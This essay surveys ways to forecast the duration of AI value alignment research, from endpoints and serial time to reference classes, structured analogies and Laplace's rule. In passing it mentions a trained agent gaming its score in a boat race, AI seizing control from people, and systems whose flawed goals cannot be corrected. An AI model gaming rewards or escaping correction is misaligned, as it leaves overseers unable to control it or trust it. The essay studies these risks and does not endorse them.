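# Historical analogies for how long AI value alignment research might take

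## What is being timed: value alignment research and its possible endpoints

Value alignment means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system act in accordance with human values. Research on it involves deciding what the system should do and getting it to do that. Nobody knows how long this research will take. No one has finished a project like it, so writers who want an estimate look to similar older efforts, such as legal codes, constitutions, large engineering programmes and scientific problems that stayed open for generations.

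Law offers the longest record of a comparable effort. For thousands of years, lawmakers and judges have tried to bring conduct into line with what a society wants, using a finite set of rules to cover an endless variety of cases. Some writers conclude that law is itself an alignment effort, applied to people instead of machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) takes a hopeful view of the comparison. It argues that AI researchers have largely overlooked what lawyers know about setting rules and applying them to new situations, and could borrow it, though only as a lower bound on good behaviour and not as a catch-all. Others find the comparison alarming because, after all those centuries, people still break laws and find loopholes that let them follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. On this view, a field with only a few years to work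 in has little reason to expect a finished result. Whether either view is right depends on what would count as finishing alignment research.

### Two problems under one name

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the challenge into a technical part and a normative part. The technical question is how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. For example, an AI assistant asked to clear an office worker's full inbox might delete every message, which fits the wording of the request but is clearly not what the worker wanted. Gabriel's own example is a boat-racing computer game in which a system trained to maximise its score circled to collect points and never finished the race.

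The normative question is what the system should do. Suppose the assistant now works perfectly, and a user deep in gambling debt asks it to find another lender. Should it do what the user intends or what is good for the user? Better engineering does not answer that, and neither does the usual definition of value alignment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the definition leaves open what or whose values are the target.

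Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and society can load in whatever values it likes later. If the technical and normative questions depend on each other, forecasting is harder. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, trains a system to make a numerical reward as large as possible. This suits moral theories that tell people to maximise something, such as total happiness, better than it suits rights, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a total. The choice of training method may therefore narrow the choice of values. Engineers also cannot avoid the normative question by having a system learn values from human behaviour, because somebody must still decide whose behaviour it learns from.

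If the simple thesis holds, philosophers and engineers can work in parallel, and the research takes as long as the slower group needs. If it fails, some of the engineering has to wait for moral choices and some of the moral choices have to wait for engineering, so the two durations partly add up. The normative side may also be less advanced, since a 2025 literature review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, found that researchers had concentrated on the technical side.

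Researchers disagree about which results count as progress in alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three uses of the term. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks people give it, others if it avoids worsening harmful trends in society, and others if it does not pursue goals that would lead it to take power from people. These aims can conflict. For example, work that stops a chatbot from stating falsehoods is progress on reliability, but a researcher worried about an AI takeover may object to it because it makes the system more competent without making its goals safer.

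### Four endpoints

An endpoint is a state of affairs that would count as success for value alignment research. Four endpoints appear in the debate, and the question "how long will it take?" has a different sort of answer for each.

The most demanding endpoint is a *settled theory*, meaning a proof, or an account as secure as a proof, that shows how to make AI systems safe and good once and for all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, describes two standards this strict. "Permanent safety" means lasting security against AI systems seizing control. "Complete alignment" means systems that fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. The argument for such strict standards is roughly that a superintelligent system, one vastly better than human experts at nearly every mental task, would pursue its long-term goals with great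 force, and people could neither restrain it nor correct it afterwards. If its goals were even slightly wrong, it would make the future worthless, so the goals have to be exactly right at the start. Carlsmith does not take these steps for granted, because people may be able to limit such a system's options, give it firm rules against certain acts, and keep the power to correct it. In that case, the world can do without a settled theory. Nobody can sensibly predict when a settled theory will arrive. It might come next year or never, and partial results give little indication of how close it is.

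A more modest endpoint is a set of *one-generation methods*, good enough to make the current or next AI systems safe to use. Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem is an ambitious version of this endpoint. It requires that people build superintelligent agents, keep control, and become able to draw safely on the agents' main useful abilities. It does not require that the same methods work on anything more capable. Instead, the first safe systems would help design their successors, or would report that they could not do so safely. The time needed could be short, but the work must be repeated for each generation, and the methods must be ready before the systems they are for. If developers release a new generation every twelve months, and each set of methods takes eighteen months and is started only after the last is finished, the research falls six months further behind with each generation,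 even if every project succeeds.

*Scaling methods* would break that cycle, because they would keep working on systems more capable than their makers. Carlsmith calls the full version "safety at all scales". The difficulty is judging what such systems produce. Kolt and colleagues describe current practice, in which people or other AI systems judge a model's outputs against a written specification and developers train the model on those judgments. The judgments are not useful for training if the judge cannot tell a sound answer from a clever bad one. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* bases its forecast on this limit, arguing that the problem is fairly easy as long as people can detect and evaluate what goes wrong, and possibly far harder once they cannot. Scaling methods could have a completion date, but nobody could confirm it in advance, because the decisive test needs systems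 that do not exist yet.

The last candidate is *upkeep*, which has no completion date. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* defends this view, comparing alignment to raising a child, staying married or running an economy. People, AI systems and circumstances all change, so the fit between them needs constant repair. A reader of the essay fairly replied that a system generally competent at managing and renegotiating that fit would itself be a solution. Both can be right, just as controlling inflation never ends even though the central bank that does it was founded on a particular date. Even on the upkeep view, then, we can time how long it takes to build the machinery for making these repairs, and how fast that machinery works once it exists.

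One forecaster can therefore say "three years" and another "never" without disagreeing about the facts, if the first means one-generation methods and the second means upkeep. Optimism about how hard the problem is also doesn't determine when it will be solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who points out that a problem can be solvable but still unsolved because someone has to do the work.

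### Calendar time, person-years and serial time

The measured length of the work also depends on the unit. Calendar time is the number of years between the start of an effort and its endpoint. A person-year measures effort and is the work one person does full time in one year. Serial time is time that adding researchers cannot shorten, because each step needs the result of the one before.

An imaginary project needs 300 person-years of work. Any number of people can share 280 of them, but the other 20 form a chain of four steps, each of which takes one researcher five years and builds on the previous step's result. Ten researchers finish the project in 30 years. Fifteen finish in 20, with one working on the chain while the other fourteen complete the shared work. Three hundred also need 20 years, because the shared work is done within a year and the others then wait for the researcher working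 on the chain. If *W* is the total person-years, *n* the number of researchers and *S* the serial time in years, the project in this example takes *W*/*n* or *S* years, whichever is larger.

Much of the dispute over alignment is about the size of *S*. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares the field with past projects in person-years and guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done. That figure is of little use for predicting a completion date if much of the remaining work is serial. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher whom Transformer quotes, thinks the risk from misaligned AI depends heavily on how hard people try. This is easier to believe if most of the work can be done in parallel, although Greenblatt's hopes also depend on international coordination, which could provide more calendar time.

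A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow, which raises *n* but does not by itself reduce *S*. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements over several rounds. AI experiments also have this "serial depth". More computers allow more experiments at once, but each experiment contains calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens that wait. Trammell expects automated researchers to coordinate more easily than people do, so their limit may be much higher than a human team's, but they would still have one.

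### When the field began

Some forecasts start from a project's age, and the age of value alignment research is disputed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), warned that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of Wiener's examples was a machine for playing war games that might win on points at the cost of national survival, because its rules of victory did not match the country's real interests. Counted from that article, the field is 66 years old in 2026. The count could start even earlier, since Jha and colleagues trace the fear of machines taking control to Alan Turing in 1951.

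Wiener stated the problem but founded no research programme. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) went further, describing at book length design features meant to make an AI benevolent. The field is 25 years old if counted from that document, and ten if counted from a third date, 2016. Jha and colleagues find that the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around then and that academic and industry researchers adopted it over the next few years. The boat-race result, also from 2016, shows that researchers could by then watch a trained system go wrong, whereas Wiener had to imagine one.

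Each date marks the start of something different (a warning, a design effort, an experimental science), and the right one depends on what the forecaster wants to compare alignment research with. The choice also affects how closely calendar time tracks the amount of work done. Jha and colleagues describe the decades after Turing as a time of "scattered attention", so most of the 66 years since Wiener's 1960 warning probably contain very few person-years of work.

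### Why the duration matters now

Alignment research has a deadline of sorts, because one-generation methods are useful only if they are ready before the systems they are meant for. Forecasts of that deadline changed sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without it. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is a report by the evaluation organisation METR, from which they infer that AI has already sped up AI progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. They add that companies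 are not on track to align such a system.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50. They disagree mainly about whether better AI systems, working with a fixed stock of computer chips, would find improvements fast enough to produce still better systems, and so on through many rounds. Other forecasts fall in between. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, and Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence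 by 2030.

These forecasts are of different events, and automating AI research is a lower bar than automating all work, but the gap between 2027 and 2040 is wide enough to change which endpoints are achievable. If the imaginary project with its 20-year chain began today, it would have completed two of its four steps by 2040 and none by the end of 2027. Its chain would have to be no more than fourteen years long to finish by 2040, and about one year long to finish in 2027. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

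The deadline is partly a choice. Carlsmith counts not building superintelligent agents as a way of avoiding the alignment problem, though this might delay or lose some of their benefits. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose November talks Mowshowitz covers, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. How long such a pause would have to last depends on the endpoint chosen.

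## Forecasting from comparable past cases

Once a forecaster has chosen an endpoint for alignment research, they can estimate how long the work will take using an inside view or an outside view. With an inside view, the forecaster lists the remaining steps and guesses how long each will last. An outside view sets most of those details aside and relies on how long similar efforts took. Anyone who cites the history of law or engineering as a guide to alignment is taking an outside view, though usually a loose one.

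*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) lists comparison classes, base rates (how often an outcome occurs in comparable cases) and historical analogies among the strategies that forecasters commonly recommend. Their appeal rests on evidence that the inside view (forecasting from the details of the case itself) errs in a predictable direction.

### The planning fallacy

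*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information is what a forecaster knows about the particular case, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information is what the forecaster knows about how similar cases turn out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. People rely on singular information even when it is scant and unreliable, and they neglect distributional information even when they have it.

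This neglect makes people underestimate how long a project will take, an error that Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy. Scientists and writers are notorious for it, despite long experience of missing their own deadlines. Engineers also underestimate how long a power station will take to repair. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but the error often persists even when people are penalized for guessing too low.

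Projects run late partly because planners ignore setbacks that are each unlikely. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. If ten independent setbacks each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65 per cent. Adding some slack to the schedule rarely helps enough, because the new estimate stays too close to the old one. An outside view avoids the problem by basing the forecast on how long earlier buildings took. Those times already include delays, so the forecaster does not need to know which setback will occur.

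People can have relevant knowledge and still not apply it. Buehler et al. (1994) describe the planning fallacy as a combination of fairly pessimistic general beliefs and optimistic predictions about the task at hand. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells Kahneman's story of a team he belonged to, which was writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Each member, including an expert on curriculum development, wrote down how many months the project still needed, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the expert to think of similar teams at the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish, and rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

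### Reference class forecasting, step by step

Reference class forecasting turns the question put to the curriculum expert into a procedure. The UK Department for Transport adopted it in 2004 to correct the budgets of large projects. Flyvbjerg helped design the department's method for roads, which shows how each step works.

1. Choose the class. It should contain enough past projects for statistics to mean something, but only projects that really resemble the new one. The department's advisers sorted transport schemes into groups with similar risks of overspending, such as roads, rail, and bridges and tunnels.
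2. Collect the distribution of outcomes. For roads the advisers used 172 completed projects. Forty per cent of these had gone over budget by no more than 10 per cent, and 80 per cent by no more than 32 per cent.
3. Place the new case in the distribution. Suppose planners estimate that a motorway will cost £100 million. If it is a typical road, a budget of £132 million gives them a four-in-five chance of not overspending. Planners who accept even odds can budget £115 million, and those who will accept only a one-in-ten risk need £145 million.
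4. Adjust for what is special about the case. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller addition only if the planners have evidence that they estimate costs much better than their predecessors did. If they estimate worse, the addition should grow.

Kahneman and Tversky have a more general rule for the last step. The forecast should lie between the class average and the estimate that the expert would give from the details alone, and it should lie closer to the average the less predictable such cases are. If *A* is the class average, *I* the expert's own estimate and *r* a number from 0 to 1 for how well such estimates have tracked outcomes before, the rule is

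forecast = *A* + *r* × (*I* − *A*).

If a class of past cases averages 40 years and a researcher expects to need 10, the forecast depends on *r*, the correlation between predictions and outcomes. It is 16 years if *r* is 0.8 and 34 years if *r* is 0.2. No one can calculate *r* for value alignment, because no researcher has a record of predicting when such problems get solved. A low guess for *r* keeps the forecast near the class average, so its accuracy depends mostly on choosing the right class.

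The case for the method is strongest in construction. Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7 per cent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 per cent more, and roads 20.4 per cent more. Rail lines also attracted about half the forecast number of passengers. Cost forecasts did not improve over the 70 years for which Flyvbjerg has data. The errors tend to make projects look better than they turn out to be, whereas errors caused by bad data or crude models would fall in both directions and shrink as methods improved. Flyvbjerg attributes the bias to optimism and to "strategic misrepresentation", meaning that promoters deliberately promise too much. Cities compete for limited national funds, and a city that gives an honest estimate may lose to one that does not. Research groups that compete for funding may face a similar temptation to promise an early finish. An outside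 view corrects for both causes, provided that whoever commissions the forecast wants an accurate one.

In its first practical use, in October 2004, the method produced estimates far below the final cost. The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh put its total cost at about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the department's figures and got £357 million for even odds of staying within budget and £400 million for a four-in-five chance. Arup warned that even these were probably low, since the plan was at an early stage. The line opened in May 2014, three years late, at a cost of about £628 million in 2004 prices. One overrun does not refute the method, because one project in five should exceed the more cautious figure, but it illustrates Flyvbjerg's concession that a forecast built on past cases may fail to predict an outcome more extreme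 than any of them.

This evidence is limited as a guide to how long alignment research might take, for two reasons. Most of Flyvbjerg's figures measure cost, and a project can run over budget without running late by the same proportion. The projects also used known technology. Flyvbjerg expects the greatest benefit where a project is new to the people planning it but ordinary elsewhere, as when a city builds its first metro. When the technology is unfamiliar, comparable projects are harder to find. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of an essentially unique prediction, for which little or no information exists about outcomes in similar cases and the expert has to work from the details. Solving alignment is surely more like finding that cure than like building a motorway.

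They suggested getting round the problem by forecasting a different quantity. The costs of new products are hard to compare across industries, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets are easier to compare, because those depend on how realistic planners are. The same method might work for research. Someone could collect scientific programmes that announced a completion date, measure how late they ran, and apply the typical delay to an alignment group's own schedule. But a programme aimed at a settled theory seldom has a schedule meaningful enough to adjust in this way.

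### Structured analogies

When there are too few past cases for statistics, forecasters can still compare them carefully. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) proposed a procedure in which experts write down their comparisons. Armstrong's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* describes the steps. Experts describe as many situations like the target as they can think of, list the similarities and differences, and rate how similar each case is overall. Then they state what each case implies for the target if it is a good guide. An administrator, not the expert, takes each expert's forecast from the outcome of the case that expert rated most similar. The most common answer across a few independent experts becomes the final forecast.

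An expert who has already decided what will happen can easily find a precedent to match. Under this procedure, the expert must also supply other precedents, with ratings, and someone else draws the conclusion.

Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight conflicts, asking experts to predict the parties' decisions. Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 per cent of the time. Letting experts collaborate did not help.

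A companion study tested unaided judgement, also on eight real conflicts. One was a dispute between Iraq and Syria in the 1970s, which the researchers disguised. Green and Armstrong gathered 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices, and the experts did barely better than the novices. More confident forecasts were not more accurate either. *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary from the study's publisher, INFORMS, reports that 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28 per cent of the time and 35 low-confidence ones 41 per cent.

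An improvement from 32 to 46 per cent is useful, but the structured forecasts were still wrong more often than right. In a magazine article, Armstrong compares the 32 per cent with 60 per cent without mentioning that the higher figure comes only from experts with direct experience of a close precedent. Those experts may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the procedure, so 46 per cent is the fairer measure of what the procedure adds.

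The experiment also tested predictions of decisions, not of durations. Forecasters picked from a short list of outcomes, such as whether a party to a dispute would back down, and estimating a number of years requires another way to combine the cases. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, notes that administrators usually take an average in which more similar cases count for more. If an expert on research programmes lists three precedents that took 12, 30 and 90 years, and rates their similarity to alignment at 8, 5 and 2 out of 10, the weighted average is (8 × 12 + 5 × 30 + 2 × 90) ÷ 15, or about 28 years. The top-rated case alone gives 12. Green and Armstrong's results don't show which of these figures to prefer. Direct experience was also one of the conditions for the 60 per cent figure, and nobody has direct experience of solving a problem like alignment.

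### One case, many classes

Every case belongs to many classes, and those classes can have very different outcomes. In 1876 the logician John Venn illustrated this with an imaginary John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis). Smith's estimated chance of reaching 61 depends on whether we use statistics for Englishmen of fifty or for consumptives. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this difficulty the problem of the reference class. Forecasters use the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own.

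Narrowing the class does not solve the problem. Kahneman and Tversky discuss a publisher who wants to predict a book's sales. The class of all hardback novels is large but too mixed to be a good comparison. Other books by the same author are a more natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new book may sell better or worse than any of them did. They suggest that books on the same topic might be the best compromise. A more principled approach is to match cases only on the features that affect the outcome. Anyone with a database of house sales can check that the number of bathrooms affects the price and the owner's eye colour does not. The same check for alignment would need a large collection of finished efforts that differed in the relevant ways, such as whether the thing under control could resist correction. No such collection exists, so forecasters choose the relevant features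 by judgement.

The choice of comparison class can change a forecast a lot. Suppose that big engineering programmes take a median of 20 years, hard scientific problems 40 years, and building new institutions 200 years. These numbers are invented for illustration, though researchers have measured how long some real reforms took. A forecaster who thinks alignment resembles all three classes gives each one a weight and combines them.

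| Weight on engineering, science and institutions | Weighted average of the medians | Time by which the chance of finishing reaches one half | Chance of finishing within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40 and 10 per cent | 46 years | 30 years | 37 per cent |
| One third each | 87 years | 46 years | 29 per cent |
| 20, 30 and 50 per cent | 116 years | 70 years | 22 per cent |

The last two columns also depend on assuming that, within each class, an unfinished effort has the same chance of finishing every year. In a class with median *m*, the chance of finishing within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), and the table combines the three classes' chances using the weights.

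The longest class, institutions, dominates the weighted average of the medians. Even with a weight of 10 per cent, it contributes 20 of the 46 years in the top row, and moving another ten percentage points from engineering to institutions adds 18 years. The chance of finishing within 20 years changes less, falling from 37 to 22 per cent between the top and bottom rows while the average more than doubles. Someone who wants to know whether alignment research can meet a deadline should therefore estimate the chance of meeting it rather than a single expected duration, because disagreement about the weights affects that chance less.

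A forecaster who is unsure whether developing one-generation methods is more like engineering or more like science can reasonably blend the two classes. But the three classes also correspond roughly to different endpoints. One-generation methods resemble an engineering programme, a settled theory resembles the solution to a scientific problem, and upkeep resembles the running of an institution. Forecasters should not use weights to average across these endpoints, because the result would not be a forecast of any of them.

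Forecasters who use only how long an effort has already lasted don't need a close analogue. Those who use past cases have to choose them, and they can choose poorly even within the right reference class.

### Efforts that never finished

Lists of how long past efforts took usually include only the successful ones, because the others have no final duration. Flyvbjerg's 172 roads, for example, were all completed. Most roads that governments start do open, so leaving out the unfinished ones does little harm to estimates of road costs. The omission is more serious when estimating how long a hard problem will take, because the missing efforts are disproportionately the slow ones.

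In a hypothetical set of ten attempts to solve similar problems, five succeeded after 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 years, and five are still under way after 12, 25, 50, 60 and 80 years. A forecaster who looks only at the successes will report a median of 20 years. That figure omits the five unfinished attempts, three of which have already lasted 50 years or more.

Statisticians treat unfinished efforts as censored, which means that their final duration is unknown but longer than the time so far. Counting them as failures would also be wrong, since some may succeed next year. An unfinished attempt that has lasted 25 years is evidence only about those 25 years. The forecaster can include such attempts with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends. For each duration at which some attempt succeeded, the forecaster takes the attempts that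 lasted at least that long, calculates the fraction that did not finish at that point, and multiplies the fractions together.

| Years since the start | Attempts still under observation | Successes | Share of attempts unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 90.0 per cent |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 78.8 per cent |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 67.5 per cent |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 54.0 per cent |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 40.5 per cent |

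The count at year 15 is eight rather than nine because it excludes the attempt that has lasted only 12 years. The share of unfinished attempts first falls below half at 40 years, so the corrected median is 40 years, twice the median of the successes. Beyond that point, there is too little data to predict with this method whether the three longest attempts will take 90 years or 900.

Treating an abandoned project as censored assumes that it would have had the same prospects as the projects that continued, but people usually abandon projects that are going badly. It is often more honest to report the chance of never finishing alongside the duration. In Kahneman's story, "seven to ten years" describes only the 60 per cent of teams that finished. Half of all the teams is five-sixths of those that finished, so a new team had an even chance of finishing by a date towards the late end of that range,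 and a 40 per cent chance of never finishing.

Selection can also make durations look too long. A mathematical problem becomes famous partly by staying open, and historians leave out problems that were solved within a month. A list of celebrated open problems therefore overstates how long a typical problem lasts, even if the forecaster handles the unsolved ones correctly. Structured analogies are also subject to selection, because the experts supply the cases that come to mind. A forecaster can avoid this bias by finding a list drawn up at the start, such as all the grants a funder awarded in a given year, and following every entry forward. Such lists are easy to find for bridges, but none exists for attempts to bring powerful agents into line with human values, so a forecaster has to assemble one from history, already knowing the outcomes.

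### Whether analogies should count as evidence

Some writers on AI risk would rather give up on analogies. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) collects comparisons of AI with alien visitors, nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and the sorcerer's apprentice. Barnett accepts that these can explain an idea to a newcomer, but objects that people choose them selectively and treat them as arguments, as if they modeled how real systems behave. For example, a podcast guest compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may seem sweet and then attack its owner as an adult. The guest could have chosen a golden retriever instead. The chimpanzee shows that a friendly manner can be misleading, but it is not evidence that AI systems will turn out that way. Barnett wants detailed arguments about the systems themselves.

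The objection that people pick precedents to suit their conclusions applies readily to durations. A pessimist can point to the centuries that people have spent on law, and an optimist can point to an engineering programme that met its goal within a decade. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* describes a more modest use of comparisons, which is to show that things with some property exist. It gives the example of cigarettes, which might persuade a technological optimist that a product can do more harm than good. Similarly, a single past case can show that a well-supported effort can take generations, or that a hard problem can be solved quickly, but not how likely either outcome is.

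Barnett accepts one kind of analogy as evidence, an example in a reference class that helps establish a base rate. But Barnett argues that even this evidence is weak until someone searches for all the relevant examples, not only those that evoke the picture they prefer.

Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier argued, in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), that the phrase "outside view" once meant reference class forecasting but had stretched to cover much else, including extending trends, deferring to experts and feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. Kokotajlo's impression was that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class. The other uses benefited undeservedly from the original method's good reputation. Someone who says "things take longer than people expect, so I'll double my estimate" chooses the size of the correction by intuition, whereas reference class forecasting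 takes it from data. Kokotajlo also rejected the claim that people must use the outside view for advanced AI because nobody has seen it arrive. The lack of precedent is a reason against using the method, which works best when there are many past cases to count.

Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and name the method they actually used. In this vocabulary, an analogy is like a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and weaker similarities. One reviewer of *Taboo "Outside View"* objected that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and nobody proposes to give up those words. Another found the broad distinction useful because reasoning from patterns differs from reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called a milder version of the advice sensible but stood by the original. For alignment forecasts, the vocabulary matters less than the underlying requirement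 that anyone who claims an outside view should be able to list the cases.

Barnett's critics replied that forecasting requires comparison. Barnett had offered a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, in which AI systems are born into human society and grow up to fill human roles. One critic noted that this sounds a lot like children. Barnett answered that the passage was openly a picture, not an argument. That is fair, but the critics' general point still holds. Extending a trend assumes that the future will resemble the past in some respect, and a detailed model of a system nobody has built draws on existing systems. With an explicit analogy, readers can at least see which resemblance it depends on.

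Both sides can accept this, and it leads to the same practical advice, that a forecaster who must rely on comparison should choose the cases by a rule. One participant in the debate proposed a useful test: a reference class is good to the extent that it is uncontroversial, and people playing "reference class tennis" are trading analogies. By that test, nobody has yet produced a reference class for alignment, and a forecast from the history of law or engineering is an analogy even if it is quantitative.

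A forecaster can choose comparable past cases in a disciplined way. The forecaster would define the endpoint and write down what makes a case eligible before looking up how long the eligible cases took. The list would include efforts that failed or are still going. Someone who did not know the durations would rate how similar each case is, so that hope for a short timeline could not bias the ratings toward quick cases. The forecaster would then publish the result under several sets of weights. If the chance of finishing by the relevant date hardly changes, the disagreement over which class of cases to use does not need to be settled. If it changes a lot, the forecaster would next investigate the similarity rating that affects it most.

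## Forecasting from the time and effort already spent

A forecaster with no close precedent for alignment research still knows roughly how long people have worked on it and that they have not finished. The forecaster can use probability theory to turn those two facts into a forecast, but the result depends heavily on how hard they think the problem looked before anyone started.

### Laplace's rule of succession

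The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. The philosopher of science John D. Norton recounts that Laplace placed the start of history 5,000 years ago, counted the sunrises since then, and expressed the result as a wager. Forecasters apply the same rule to projects by treating each year without success as a failed trial.

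The rule assumes that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, and that before the first year every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible. Each failure makes the low values more plausible. After *n* failed years, the chance that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance for the year after that is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions over *m* years, most terms cancel and leave (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1 + *m*). The chance of success is the remainder:

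chance of success within *m* years = *m*/(*n* + 1 + *m*).

If alignment research began in 2016, *n* is 10 and the chance of success within another ten years is 48 per cent. The chance falls to 28 per cent if it began in 2001, and to 13 per cent if it began with Wiener's warning in 1960. These forecasts differ only in the assumed start date, not in the state of the research. The rule also gives even odds that an effort will last at least another *n* + 1 years, which is 11, 26 or 67 years for these three dates.

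In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Tom Davidson, an AI forecasting researcher, suggests starting the count when success first becomes significantly more likely. For example, London's Gherkin tower was not built until 2003, so the years before then are not evidence of its safety. If no start date stands out, Davidson recommends averaging the forecasts from several dates. The average for these three is just under 30 per cent, which is still too high because the rule has a more serious fault than its sensitivity to the start date.

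With *n* at zero, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent within ten. Nobody should have believed that about alignment in 2001. People know before they start that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year, but the rule doesn't account for this. The excess optimism persists in later forecasts until the record of failure is long enough to outweigh it.

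The estimate also depends on the unit of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) give the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Treating the decade as a single trial gives a 33 per cent chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 48 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil remove the discrepancy by making the trials infinitely short. After *T* years without success, the chance of success within the next *t* years is then *t*/(*T* + *t*), which is 50 per cent in the earthquake example. They warn that their version does particularly badly when success was always likely to take a long time and the record is short. Alignment research meets both conditions, whichever starting date is used.

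### Starting from a lower chance

The obvious fix is to start with a more sensible chance of success in the first year. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses this approach to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. A prior is a probability assigned before seeing the evidence. Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because they use general knowledge about how hard such projects tend to be, but no details of the research itself.

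In place of Laplace's even spread, Davidson uses a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for an unknown probability. The simplest version for this purpose, Beta(1, *b*), favours low yearly chances more strongly as *b* rises. The chance of success in the first year is 1/(1 + *b*), and after *n* years of failure

chance of success within *m* years = *m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*).

Setting *b* to 1 gives Laplace's rule again. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 per cent, *b* is 99, and after 25 years of failure the chance of success in the next ten is 10/134, or about 7.5 per cent. Laplace's rule gave 28 per cent for the same record.

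*b* is also the median duration, because the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of success within the first *b* years. A forecaster can therefore estimate it from a reference class. Davidson lists 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to develop, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, 75 is probably too low. Davidson's cautious estimate for such technologies is a 25 per cent chance of success within a century, which puts *b* near 300. The optimistic estimate is a 50 per cent chance within 50 years.

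Mathematical conjectures are a better source of data. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) tracked conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, including unsolved ones, and found that about half were still open after 100 years. Davidson derives from this a chance of about 1 in 170 per year that a conjecture will be resolved.

| Source of *b* | *b* | Start in 2016 | Start in 2001 | Start in 1960 |
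|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1 | 47.6% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| Ambitious technologies, optimistic | 49 | 14.5% | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Ambitious technologies, median of the 11 | 75 | 10.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| A 1 per cent chance in the first year | 99 | 8.4% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 169 | 5.3% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Ambitious technologies, cautious | 299 | 3.1% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

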